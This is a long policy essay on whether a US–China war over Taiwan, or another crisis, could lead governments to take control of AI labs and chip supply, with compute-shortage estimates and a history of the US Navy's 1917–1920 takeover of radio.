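# War over Taiwan or another great-power crisis as a route to wartime government control of AI development

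## The forecast that war would put AI under government control

Governments might take emergency control of the AI industry in a war between great powers, or in a crisis close to one. They would tell AI companies, and the firms that supply them with chips and computers, what to produce, for whom and on what terms. Forecasters and policy writers raise this possibility most often in connection with Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims and that the United States might defend. They reason that governments took control of important industries in earlier wars, and that AI now looks like an important industry with military uses.

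Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training and running those models takes a great deal of compute, meaning processing power in chips and data centers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates this year's spending on compute clusters by the biggest American technology companies at about $670 billion, or roughly 2 percent of US GDP. Most of that money goes toward buying or housing AI chips, the specialized processors designed by firms such as Nvidia and Google. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the advanced ones, and according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*, the United States could not secure its AI supply chain without Taiwan's cooperation.

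Armed forces and spy agencies already want what the labs make. In June 2026 The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* noted reports that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos, then Anthropic's most capable model, to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. China's military, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, has been building AI into autonomous systems, operational planning and battlefield simulations. Compute matters to defense for the same reason, since a data center that serves office workers can also serve an army. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, has urged Congress and the administration to address a "strategic compute shortage" so that the country can use frontier AI for national defense. (OpenAI wants more compute anyway, so it has an interest in that argument.)

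### Degrees of control

People usually call the outcome "nationalization", which lumps together measures that differ enormously in what they demand of a firm. Running from the lightest to the heaviest, they are:

1. Demand for information: the government makes a firm disclose what it is doing. President Biden's executive order of 2023 required developers of powerful models to hand over safety-test results and details of large compute clusters, as The Cairo Review recounts.
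2. Voluntary contract: the government buys, and the firm may refuse its terms. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon, Lawfare reported, prohibited the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.
3. Priority-rated order: the firm must by law accept the order and fill it ahead of its other customers. The Pentagon could order 50,000 AI chips and receive them before a cloud company that had ordered months earlier.
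4. Allocation: the government rations a scarce good among all its users. The GAIN Act, a proposal that Defense One (2025) described, comes near this, since it would require chipmakers to offer chips to US companies before selling them to China.
5. Direction of operations: officials decide what a firm trains, runs or releases. In 2026 the US government had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to its model Fable 5.
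6. Seizure: the government takes possession of a firm's plant or property, for a time or for good. Officials might take over one lab's data center and give it to another lab.
7. Ownership: the government holds some or all of the shares. The Trump administration has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel.

American law supports some forms of government control much better than others. The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 lets the president prioritize, allocate and finance production for national defense. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government can still use it to put priority ratings on orders. The act's power to requisition property lapsed on June 30, 1953, according to congressional testimony by Levin (2025). How the government can use the DPA against an AI lab remains contested. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026)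 examined the question after the defense secretary threatened to use the act against the company.

Ownership comes last in the list because it is the most formal step, but it doesn't necessarily give a government the most control. A government with a minority stake in Intel has a claim on the company's profits but may have little say over who gets its chips next month. The US government owned no part of Anthropic during the Fable 5 dispute but still affected who could use the model. The Cairo Review concludes that the contest has moved from ownership to authority, above all the authority to decide when a model is safe to release. It makes a similar point about China, where officials have less reason to expropriate a private lab because they can steer it through licensing, procurement and the supply of compute. Ownership also brings disputes over compensation, liability and intellectual property,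 which a government in a hurry would rather avoid.

A frontier lab is also hard to seize. In the spring 2026 essay *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who worked on the technical side of such a lab, finds the comparison between labs and steel mills about half right. Both use huge amounts of capital and energy to turn raw inputs into valuable outputs. But a steel mill has a recipe, while a lab depends on the unwritten knowledge of a few researchers. Many of them are already rich, and they can leave for a competitor because California does not enforce non-compete agreements. Meta offered researchers pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars and still failed to regain a place among the leaders.

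The essay then imagines a dispute that escalates from access to an existing model, to an order to retrain it, to government board seats. Senior staff leave, the remaining teams slow down, investors lower their valuation of the company, and the government ends up in control of a lab that is no longer at the frontier. This scenario concerns one unwilling company in peacetime, and researchers who would resign over a contract clause might well stay during a war. Still, it suggests that in an emergency, a government could take control of hardware more easily than of research. By jhallard's estimate, a government could repurpose existing data centers within weeks, provided the lab that received them could run them.

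### The forecast as a chain of conditions

The forecast that war would put AI under government control comes true only if five events all happen. The table gives each event a probability, assuming the events above it have happened. The numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Condition | Invented probability, given the rows above |
|---|---|
| A great-power war or acute crisis occurs in the period | 0.30 |
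| It creates a chip shortage or a military need for AI | 0.80 |
| The government has the legal power to act, or soon gets it | 0.90 |
| It uses that power on AI firms or chipmakers | 0.50 |
| The control outlasts the emergency | 0.40 |

The probability of the whole chain is the product of the rows:

0.30 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.40 ≈ 0.043

That is about 4 percent. Dropping the final row gives the probability that control happens at all, whether or not it lasts, which is 0.108, or about 11 percent. So two people who agree on every number can seem to disagree because one means a few months of rationing and the other means a permanent change in who runs AI.

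The fourth row is the chance that Washington rations AI chips given that a crisis has already created a shortage or a military need and that it has the power to ration them. The chance in an ordinary year may be tiny, and using that figure here would make the forecast look absurd. The probabilities in the rows are also related. A two-week standoff at sea and a year of fighting both count as crises, but the long war makes a shortage, new legislation and the use of that legislation more likely, so a careful forecaster would estimate the whole chain separately for each.

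The chain also leaves out every route to control that needs no war. Suppose, again with an invented number, that the government would impose the same degree of control with probability 0.15 if no crisis came. In a crisis the three middle rows give 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.36. The overall probability of control is then

(0.30 × 0.36) + (0.70 × 0.15) = 0.108 + 0.105 = 0.213

With these figures, a crisis makes government control 2.4 times as likely, but about half of the total probability of control comes from futures without a crisis. So a forecaster can be right that the government will take control of AI but wrong that war will be the cause.

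### Who has forecast what

The best-known forecasts of government control rely heavily on routes that don't require a war. The most influential is *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. Its chapter *IV. The Project* predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do mental work about as well as people can. Aschenbrenner expects the power of the technology, frightening demonstrations of it and the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs to bring this about, even if the country is "lucky enough to not be in a major war". The project need not involve literal nationalization. The labs might merge "voluntarily" and work for the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does.

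Aschenbrenner does share the war forecast's view that governments ignore a threat for too long and then do a great deal at once. One example is March 2020, when the United States shut down within weeks and Congress appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. Another is the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein's letter reached President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi then received only $6,000 for research, and the full-scale effort did not begin until December 1941. By then Europe had been at war for more than two years, whereas Aschenbrenner's forecast does not include a war.

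Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the essay's predictions in May 2026 and found that most of the technology and infrastructure predictions had come true or were on course, while most of the political ones were unfulfilled. The labs had not merged, Congress had not approved trillions of dollars, and the government had not invoked the DPA for such a project. This counts against the forecast but does not refute it, because some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later.

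*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, follows a fictional American lab, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival. In February 2027 a US cabinet member raises the idea of nationalizing OpenBrain. The president's advisers warn that this could ruin the lab's productivity, and the president only adds security requirements to its defense contract. After China steals the lab's model, military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team. By August the White House has a contingency plan to use the Defense Production Act to take trailing companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 percent.

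That plan looks like seizure, and because the act's requisition power is gone, the president would have to stretch the power to allocate or ask Congress for a new law. Kokotajlo and Lifland concede in a note that if the companies' chiefs resisted, it would be "a huge political and legal nightmare". In one of AI 2027's two endings, the United States combines its leading AI projects. Scott Alexander, another co-author, still does not expect full nationalization. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he predicts that governments will come to treat AI companies rather like uranium miners.

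Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke made the case in 2024 for gradual control, which they called "soft nationalization". They expect Washington to combine many smaller measures, such as oversight, limits on customers, security rules and control over compute, adding more as its worries grow, and to turn to a full takeover only as a last resort. Several of the parent companies are worth more than a trillion dollars, their AI work is closely tied to the rest of their business, and a takeover would wreck the private competition that put the United States ahead. The strongest argument for the war forecast is that these reasons, though good in ordinary times, are weaker in a war, because a government that fears defeat will put up with lawsuits and a fall in share prices.

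The Cairo Review takes up the same idea two years later and calls a formal takeover a "crisis option". It expects Washington first to gain visibility into labs, then to attach conditions to what they may release, and then to integrate them into defense work, with priority access to chips and power. It treats nationalization as a serious possibility only if those measures fail or a crisis intervenes. The developments it lists that might push Washington further include military dependence on AI and a Chinese breakthrough, but not a war over Taiwan. It lists such a war only for Beijing, along with sanctions that threaten China's access to compute. Even then, it expects tighter licensing and control over the supply of compute before any expropriation.

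### Wars about AI and wars that draw AI in

In most of these accounts, AI is the cause of any war. Chinese officials in the *AI 2027* story discuss blockading or invading Taiwan to cancel America's advantage in chips, and *AI 2027* concludes that a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, will end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender". In *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, Sosis argues instead that China has reasons to move on Taiwan that have nothing to do with AI. Its leaders want unification, its military aims to be ready by 2027, and slower growth and an aging population may persuade its leaders that their best chance is soon. When Sosis wrote, users of the prediction market Manifold put the probability of an invasion at around 22 percent by the end of 2027 and 37 percent before 2030. Sosis, who claims no expertise on China, thought the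 first figure a bit high.

The two kinds of war would affect the chain differently. If governments fight over AI, they have probably already taken firm control of their labs, as both do in *AI 2027* before any shooting starts. Control then helps cause the war, so it would be a mistake to count this as war producing control. Because the labs would also be at stake in the war, officials would care most about secrecy and pooled compute, and would have little reason to give up control while the rivalry lasted.

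A war over sovereignty would affect AI companies indirectly, through chip shortages and military demand. To manage these, the government would most naturally impose priority-rated orders and allocation on chipmakers and data centers. Officials who cared little about advanced models could send scarce chips to weapons makers and leave AI labs short. Sosis suggests that Washington might even give China better access to Taiwan's chip production as part of a settlement. Sosis also suggests that leaders might recognize the importance of AGI during the fighting. The war could then shift from territory to AI, with secret government projects and attacks on data centers.

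The weight this argument deserves depends on whether war or superintelligence comes first, and Sosis accepts that anyone confident that superintelligence will be close before 2030 should discount it. Sosis also had in mind a war that starts before either government takes advanced AI very seriously. That is now harder to picture for the United States, since The Cairo Review describes Anthropic engineers working inside the National Security Agency on cyber operations against China. If fighting over Taiwan began now, the American government would already be a military customer of the labs and would stand to lose if their compute ran short.

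## What losing Taiwan's chips would do to AI computing

A war or blockade would stop new AI chips from leaving Taiwan, but the chips already installed in Texas or Virginia would keep working. The labs' compute shortage would grow over months, as the compute that companies had planned for failed to arrive. Its severity would depend mostly on how long Taiwan stayed cut off.

### From design to data center

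American firms design most AI chips and could keep doing so without Taiwan, but they rely on Taiwan to manufacture them. A fabrication plant, or fab, builds circuits on silicon discs called wafers, which are then cut into dies, the pieces that do the calculating. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), puts the Taiwanese company TSMC's share of the world's most advanced chips at roughly 90 percent. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) puts Taiwan's share of the chips behind the leading AI models at virtually all.

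A die then needs packaging, which joins it to other dies and to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds it data. According to the trade publication I-Connect007, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips contains two large dies and eight stacks of this memory. TSMC joins them using CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the packaging method for nearly every major AI chip. An assembler then builds the packaged chips into servers.

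| Step | Dependence on Taiwan | Capacity elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Low | Mostly in the United States |
| Fabrication | TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, nearly all of them in Taiwan | One TSMC fab in Arizona; Samsung and Intel |
| High-bandwidth memory | Low, though some stacks contain a TSMC die | Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea; Micron of the United States |
| Advanced packaging | All of TSMC's CoWoS plants as of late 2025 | Intel's rival method; Arizona plants expected from 2027 or 2028 |
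| Server assembly | Taiwanese firms do much of it, partly abroad | Foxconn in Houston, Wistron in Dallas |

A blockade of Taiwan would also hold up AI chips made in the United States, because chips fabricated in Arizona still go to Taiwan for packaging. In July 2026 TSMC's Arizona plant produced some of its first dies for Nvidia's GB300, and Saleem (2026), in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*, reported that they had to cross the Pacific before they could go into servers. James (2026), in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*, had described the same reliance on Taiwanese packaging three weeks earlier.

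The Arizona plant's second limitation is that it makes 4-nanometer chips, while Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin and Google's latest processors use TSMC's 3-nanometer process, which is a generation ahead. TSMC planned to start moving equipment into a second Arizona fab in the last quarter of 2026 and into a third in September 2027, and had only begun preparing the site for a fourth (Chen 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). TSMC also plans two packaging plants of its own in Arizona and has signed a ten-year packaging agreement with the American firm Amkor, according to a June report (Chen 2026, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*).

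TSMC raised its planned Arizona investment to $265 billion on its July earnings call (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). It is also building 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan, so capacity will keep growing there as well as in Arizona. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought the United States was unlikely to gain any meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030, and nothing in the 2026 schedule suggests that was too pessimistic.

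Samsung and Intel could make some of the missing chips, but not soon. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told analysts that changing manufacturers takes about five years, because a customer has to learn the new process, test designs on it and wait for capacity. Wei has an interest in customers believing this, but CNAS estimates that building a fab alone takes two to four years, and sometimes longer. Estimates of the recovery time vary widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one report in which other firms catch up with TSMC in 20 months, and a discussion in which world microprocessor output stays at early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years.

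Some shortcuts might help in an emergency. Intel's packaging method, EMIB-T, was attracting TSMC's customers by mid-2026, and TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, welcomed it. Some Nvidia products, such as the RTX Pro 6000, don't need TSMC's CoWoS packaging. A government desperate for chips could presumably have TSMC's Arizona plants make more of these, and accept that they are worse suited to training the largest models.

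### A shortage before any crisis

A cutoff would hit an industry with no spare capacity. CNAS argued in May 2026 that chip production had become what limited the growth of AI computing. In 2024 and 2025 the most common obstacle had been electricity for data centers. By early 2026 TSMC had reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity, and was running its 3-nanometer lines at or above their planned limit, partly by postponing maintenance. Customers had booked all the output of the fourth Arizona fab before construction began.

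Much of CNAS's evidence consists of executives saying they want more chips, which is weak support because executives tend to say that. Rental prices are stronger evidence. Computing power normally gets cheaper as better hardware arrives, yet renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2023, costs more than it did several years ago.

CNAS and TSMC differ slightly on where the bottleneck is. In May CNAS passed on an industry assessment that CoWoS capacity was "tight but easing", and placed the worst shortages in dies and memory. In July Wei said that TSMC's packaging was tight enough to limit customers' growth. If Wei is right, packaging is both the step that depends most on Taiwan and one of the scarcest. Memory would probably stop being scarce after a cutoff, because the Korean plants would have plenty of it and there would be few new dies to attach it to.

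### Stock and flow: a worked example

A cutoff would stop almost all new deliveries of AI chips, but the number already installed would shrink only as chips failed. Both are usually measured in H100-equivalents, which count each chip by how many operations it can perform per second compared with an H100.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. *Largest AI Data Center*, also based on Epoch's data, gives 20.2 million for March 31, 2026. The stock roughly tripled in 2025, and Epoch thinks current spending supports growth of two to three times a year. Growth of 2.5 times a year from either figure gives about 40 million at the end of 2026, when the hypothetical cutoff begins.

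Three more numbers are needed:

- Chips in transit: Epoch assumes about three months between the sale of a chip and its first use. At this rate of growth, roughly 10 million H100-equivalents would be waiting for installation. (Some would be sitting in Taiwanese server factories, so this is generous.)
- Production without Taiwan: 5 percent of what the world would otherwise have added. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of chip shipments in the last quarter of 2025, gives Huawei 132,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3 percent of the total. The other 2 percent is a guess at what Arizona, Samsung and Intel could finish without Taiwanese packaging.
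- Failures: 5 percent a year, which is also a guess. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says only that AI hardware generally lasts several years and that the exact figure is controversial.

In millions of H100-equivalents, compute *t* years after the cutoff, once the chips in transit are running, is then

50 × 0.95^*t* + 0.05 × (40 × 2.5^*t* − 50)

The first term is the surviving stock. The second is the small flow that continues.

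| Time after cutoff | No crisis (millions) | Cutoff (millions) | Cutoff as share of no-crisis path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 63 | 49 | 78% |
| 12 months | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 24 months | 250 | 55 | 22% |

The world would have more compute two years into the cutoff than on the day it began. Existing AI services could continue, and an army could still run today's models. But after one year companies would have half the compute they had expected, and after two years less than a quarter, so a lab that wanted to train a much larger model would have to take chips from other uses.

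Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results after 24 months, again in millions.

| Assumption changed | No crisis | Cutoff | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 55 | 195 |
| Growth of 2 times a year | 160 | 51 | 109 |
| Growth of 3 times a year | 360 | 61 | 299 |
| No production without Taiwan | 250 | 45 | 205 |
| 20% production without Taiwan | 250 | 85 | 165 |
| 2% of chips fail each year | 250 | 58 | 192 |
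| 15% of chips fail each year | 250 | 46 | 204 |

The shortfall depends most on how fast computing would have grown without the cutoff, because the cutoff mainly prevents growth. That growth rate is hard to predict. Epoch warns that spending on AI chips and data centers is already approaching $1 trillion a year and may not keep rising so fast after 2026, which makes the slower path at least as plausible for the second year. The amount of compute still available depends most on production outside Taiwan. Failures make little difference over two years but would matter much more over five.

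If a blockade lasted less than about three months, chips already in transit would keep installed compute growing for most of that time, so a shortage alone would give officials little reason to intervene. Fear of a shortage might prompt them to act sooner. Chip buyers placed duplicate orders during the pandemic-era shortage, and they would probably do so again within days of a blockade.

### Why scarcity makes allocation attractive

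In normal times a government that needs compute can rent it, and the cloud company can order more chips. After a cutoff, every chip the Pentagon took would be unavailable to some other user, perhaps for years. CNAS already calls the distribution of chips zero-sum, and wants the United States to make sure "every chip is put to its highest-value use". It applies this principle to exports and to subsidies for researchers and doesn't propose rationing at home, but an official who wanted to ration chips could cite the same principle.

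Rationing would be fairly easy to administer because a few companies own most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Washington could therefore ration most of it through orders to five American companies, although some of their chips are in data centers abroad, where the host government might object. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent compute from such companies, so Washington could change what either lab was able to train without ordering the lab to do anything.

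Officials would also have existing chips to reassign. By Epoch's estimate, the five AI developers with the most compute used less than half the world total at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to ordinary cloud customers and to recommender systems, such as those that choose what people see on Instagram. Whole data centers can also switch users, as when xAI agreed in 2026 to rent all of its Colossus 1 site, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic.

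The largest increase in compute would come from giving one lab everyone else's chips. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, an amateur simulation built on the AI 2027 scenario, has an invasion cut the flow of new chips to American AI companies by a factor of 12 to 18. It then gives the leading lab its rivals' compute, as the White House plans to do in AI 2027, for the same 2.5-fold gain, which equals a full year of normal growth in the worked example above. The simulation's numbers are rough, but pooling would look more tempting in a shortage because a lab could no longer get the same increase by waiting for deliveries.

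A chip shortage would not necessarily lead to government allocation, because prices would also ration chips and the Pentagon can outbid most customers. The case for compulsion is strongest if long contracts have tied up the available compute, or if officials think the highest bidders are using it for the wrong purposes.

### Would America or China lose more?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if China invaded Taiwan, the West would lose far more of its capacity to build and run AI than China would. The West depends on Taiwan for its best chips, while China's annual spending on its own chip industry is equivalent to the CHIPS Act, the 2022 US chip subsidy law. They think an invasion could reverse the West's advantage in chips and might even give China a decisive lead in AI.

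Sosis is less sure, because China also depends on Taiwan for much of its compute, and in a war the United States would almost certainly stop selling it chips and crack down on smuggling. The United States would still have TSMC's Arizona fab and whatever Intel could produce, so Sosis thinks it might keep much of its lead. In this view, the outcome depends on how quickly American chip production grows compared with Chinese production. Sosis mentions America's larger existing stock of chips only in a footnote, about the case where each side disables the other's fabs.

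China's output of AI chips is still small. According to Voronoi's figures for late 2025, Nvidia alone shipped about 22 times as much computing capacity as Huawei. According to a November 2026 report on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick write that Chinese firms struggle to make chips in quantity without the advanced lithography machines covered by US export restrictions.

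By a rough calculation, the American lead might last until 2029 or 2030. At the end of 2026 the five big cloud companies would own about 28 million of the 40 million H100-equivalents in the example. Huawei was making about half a million a year at the end of 2025. Suppose that the Americans add no chips and 5 percent of theirs fail each year. Huawei's new chips would then overtake the five companies' remaining stock in 2030 if its output doubled every year, or in 2029 if it tripled. China's other chipmakers would bring the date forward. Arizona should be packaging chips by 2028 unless the war reaches it, which could push the date back.

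Hendrycks and colleagues are probably right that the West would lose more new chips, and Sosis is probably right that the United States would stay ahead for the first few years. China could take the lead in total compute only if the cutoff lasted a long time, production in Arizona failed, Chinese output grew much faster than the figures so far suggest, or China captured Taiwan's fabs in working order. Sosis expects, though, that in a shooting war one side or the other would destroy much of the island's chip industry.

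A lead of three or four years might not reassure officials in Washington much. By the example's figures, Huawei's share of the world's new AI compute would jump from about 3 percent to about 60 percent as soon as the supply of Taiwan's chips stopped.

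## The US Navy's takeover of radio, 1917–1920

The US government has taken over a young, privately run technology in wartime before. On April 6, 1917, the day the country entered the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson ordered the Navy to take over whatever radio stations it needed and allowed it to close the rest. The Navy ran American radio for almost three years. The Secretary of the Navy tried to make the arrangement permanent, but Congress refused.

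Radio at the time was about twenty years old and mostly carried Morse code between ships and the shore. Broadcasting to the public did not yet exist. The Marconi Wireless Telegraph Company of America had bought most of its competitors and held close to a monopoly of the commercial business, according to *United States Navy's Contributions to Radio and Communications Industries* (Howeth, 1963), a chapter of the Navy's official history. The company was a subsidiary of British Marconi, which worried the Navy a good deal. The Navy was the country's largest user of radio, and had 55 shore stations at the start of 1917, according to *The United States Naval Communication Service* (Bryant, 1919), an address to a meeting of engineers.

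### A power already in the law

Wilson needed no new legislation to take over private radio stations. The Radio Act of 1912 required them to hold a federal license, and every license allowed the president, in time of "war or public peril or disaster", to close the station, remove its equipment or give control of it to a government department, with fair compensation to the owner. Apart from its preamble, the U.S. State Department's text of *Executive Order No. 2585* (1917) is three sentences long, and one of them authorizes the secretary of the Navy to take whatever action he thinks necessary.

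American Marconi already knew the Navy would use this kind of force. In 1914, while the United States was still neutral, Wilson told the Navy to censor international radio messages. The company disputed the order, and the Navy shut its station at Siasconset, Massachusetts, for three and a half months. The company lost in court and agreed to follow the rules, as White recounts in *Radio During World War One (1914-1919)*.

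Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels had wanted much more than emergency powers well before the war. In December 1916 he asked Congress to buy every commercial station within two years and to license no new ones. His main reason was interference, because radio signals spread in all directions and stations that transmit at once can drown each other out. In *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to President Woodrow Wilson* (1917), a letter he drafted a week before the declaration of war and marked "Do not send", Daniels called radio "a natural Government monopoly". In *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to Congress* (1917), dated the same day, he told legislators that authority to run or close stations once war broke out "is not sufficient".

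A House committee was still considering a bill along these lines when the United States broke off relations with Germany. So the war temporarily gave Daniels something he had already asked for and Congress had not granted.

### The Navy's stations and suppliers

According to Bryant, the Navy took over 59 commercial stations and built 67 more during the war. It closed the other private stations, including every amateur one. Later in April Daniels suspended all private licenses for shore stations and threatened to confiscate the equipment of anyone who kept operating. White notes that a private citizen could not lawfully own even a working receiver. The Navy still carried some commercial messages for a fee.

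The Navy could run the stations because it already employed radio operators. It had 1,031 in January 1917 and trained about 7,000 more by the end of the war. The Navy Department sent around 125,000 dispatches in the year before the war and about a million between April 1918 and April 1919.

The Navy controlled the manufacturers more loosely and never took over a radio factory. As Howeth (1963) describes in *Procurement and Installation of Radio Equipment During World War I*, the Army and Navy first divided the industry between them to avoid bidding against each other. The Army had first call on General Electric and Western Electric, and the Navy on the smaller firms. Commander Stanford Hooper, the head of the Navy's radio division, then dropped competitive bidding, assigned each firm the equipment it could make best, and gave it two days to name a price. Firms that asked too much had to work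 for their costs plus 10 percent.

Several companies responded to the new contracts by trying to hire away each other's engineers, and Hooper's bureau told them to stop or lose their orders. When only one firm knew how to make an item, the Navy directed it to teach a second. A few firms refused until officials mentioned that the government might take over their plants. The Navy never carried out this threat, but used it to secure allocation and the transfer of trade secrets. Howeth reports that a lack of radio equipment did not delay any ship during the war, though that claim comes from the Navy bureau that bought the equipment.

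### How an indemnity broke the patent deadlock

The Navy's other problem was legal. By 1916 rival companies owned the inventions needed to build a good radio set, and they were suing one another. The most important invention was the three-element vacuum tube, a glass bulb that used a weak signal to control a stronger current and could detect, amplify and generate radio waves. In September 1916 a court ruled that the De Forest company had infringed Marconi's patent on an earlier, two-element tube, and that Marconi had infringed De Forest's patent on the three-element one. After that, nobody could lawfully make the three-element tube unless both companies agreed, according to *The Navy and the Patent Situation* (Howeth, 1963).

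Government work offered a way around this. A 1910 law allowed a patent owner to sue the United States for compensation if the government used an invention without a license. When Marconi tried to stop a Navy supplier, Emil Simon, from using one of its patents, two lower courts ruled that Marconi's only remedy was to seek damages from the government. Suppliers concluded that they were safe and began building to Navy designs that used whatever inventions worked best.

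In March 1918 the Supreme Court reversed the Simon decision and made the suppliers liable, and the suppliers threatened to stop production. Within four weeks Franklin D. Roosevelt, then acting secretary of the Navy, wrote to the De Forest company and accepted, on the government's behalf, certain responsibilities for patent claims. He planned to send similar letters to other firms as needed. On July 1 Congress put into law the principle that if a company used an invention in work for the United States, the patent's owner could sue only the United States, and only for money.

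A patent owner can normally get a court order to halt a factory's production. Under the indemnity, the owner had to let production continue and ask the government for payment afterwards. Companies could therefore make three-element tubes for the military while they could not safely sell them to anyone else.

It is hard to say how much of the increase in tube production came from the indemnity, because military orders would have raised production anyway (the Navy alone needed more than 10,000 radio sets). The best evidence of the indemnity's effect comes from the months after the war, when it no longer applied. The factories and engineers were still there, and shipowners wanted tubes, but patent disputes kept tubes off the public market. The inventor Edwin Armstrong testified that it was "absolutely impossible" to make workable equipment without using practically every invention then known.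 In January 1920 the Navy was pleading with General Electric and the telephone company AT&T to reach an agreement, because some ships could not buy the tubes they needed to hear each other's distress calls.

The indemnity was cheap. A government board reviewed 1,400 contracts covering $40.4 million of radio equipment. Seven firms had claimed a total of $14.9 million, and 17 others had not specified an amount. In 1921 the board recommended paying $2.9 million, about 7 percent of what the equipment had cost. Congress would not pay on the board's recommendation alone, and the companies settled most of the claims through the courts.

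### The attempt to keep control

Daniels prepared for peacetime by buying much of the commercial radio industry. In May 1918 the Navy paid $1.6 million for the stations and patents of the Federal Telegraph Company, Marconi's main rival on the Pacific coast. The stated purpose was to keep them out of Marconi's hands. The Navy also tried to buy the radio sets that Marconi leased to merchant ships. Marconi would sell them only if the Navy bought its coastal stations too, and Daniels readily agreed. The deal closed on November 30, 1918, 19 days after the armistice. The two purchases added 53 stations to the Navy's own and left only 16 commercial shore stations that it did not own, according to the New York Herald's *Navy's Control of Radio a Big Factor in War* (1918).

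Owning the stations did not give the Navy a monopoly, though, because Marconi could build new ones next to them once the president's wartime powers ended. To prevent that, Daniels needed Congress to pass the Alexander bill, which Missouri congressman Joshua Alexander had introduced and Congress had left unfinished in 1917. Hearings resumed on December 12, 1918.

The hearings went badly for the Navy. Representative Edmonds of Pennsylvania complained that the committee had declined to approve purchases of commercial stations and that Daniels then "took over the commercial systems without the consent of Congress". Marconi led the opposition, as it had before the war, with help from a new lobby called the National Wireless Association. The Navy offered an amendment that mostly satisfied amateur operators. On January 16, 1919, the committee voted unanimously to shelve the bill, and Congress never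 took it up again.

Howeth (1963), in *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly*, attributes much of the failure to the elections of November 1918, in which the Republicans, who favored private industry, won both houses. The elections can't fully explain it, because the newly elected members had not yet taken their seats, and the committee's unanimous vote means that Daniels's fellow Democrats abandoned the bill too. His purchases probably also hurt him. He had hoped to present Congress with an existing monopoly, and some members resented this.

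In July 1919 Wilson approved the return of the stations to their owners on March 1, 1920, but by then the Navy had bought most of them. Congress let the Navy's stations carry commercial messages only where private service was inadequate. This permission was initially for two years, and Congress extended it twice before making it permanent in 1927. Congress also kept the president's emergency power over radio, which now covers a threat of war as well as war.

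### RCA, the private alternative

Most naval officers cared less about public ownership than about keeping the British out, and after the vote they looked for another way. Their opportunity came with the Alexanderson alternator, a General Electric machine that was the best transmitter available for sending messages across an ocean. British Marconi wanted exclusive use of it and had offered about $3 million for 24 complete transmitters.

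Hooper and Rear Admiral William Bullard, the director of naval communications, met General Electric's directors in New York in April 1919. Bullard told Owen Young, the executive handling the matter, that the president himself was concerned. The directors voted to end the talks with Marconi. The officers had only appealed to patriotism, on behalf of a large customer, and had used no wartime power. The decision left General Electric without a buyer for a machine that had cost over $1 million to develop, so the company and the Navy agreed that General Electric should set up a radio company to use it.

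The officers and the company drafted a charter in which the Navy promised to ask Congress for a private monopoly of long-distance radio. Daniels would not commit to it because he still preferred public ownership. General Electric went ahead anyway and bought out the British shareholders of American Marconi, who feared that Congress might otherwise legislate against foreign control. On October 17, 1919, it incorporated the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). Only American citizens could be directors or officers, and foreigners could vote no more than 20 percent of the shares. *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America* (Howeth, 1963) quotes a remark that the only change Marconi's staff noticed was a different name on the paycheck. Bullard attended board meetings to give the government's views.

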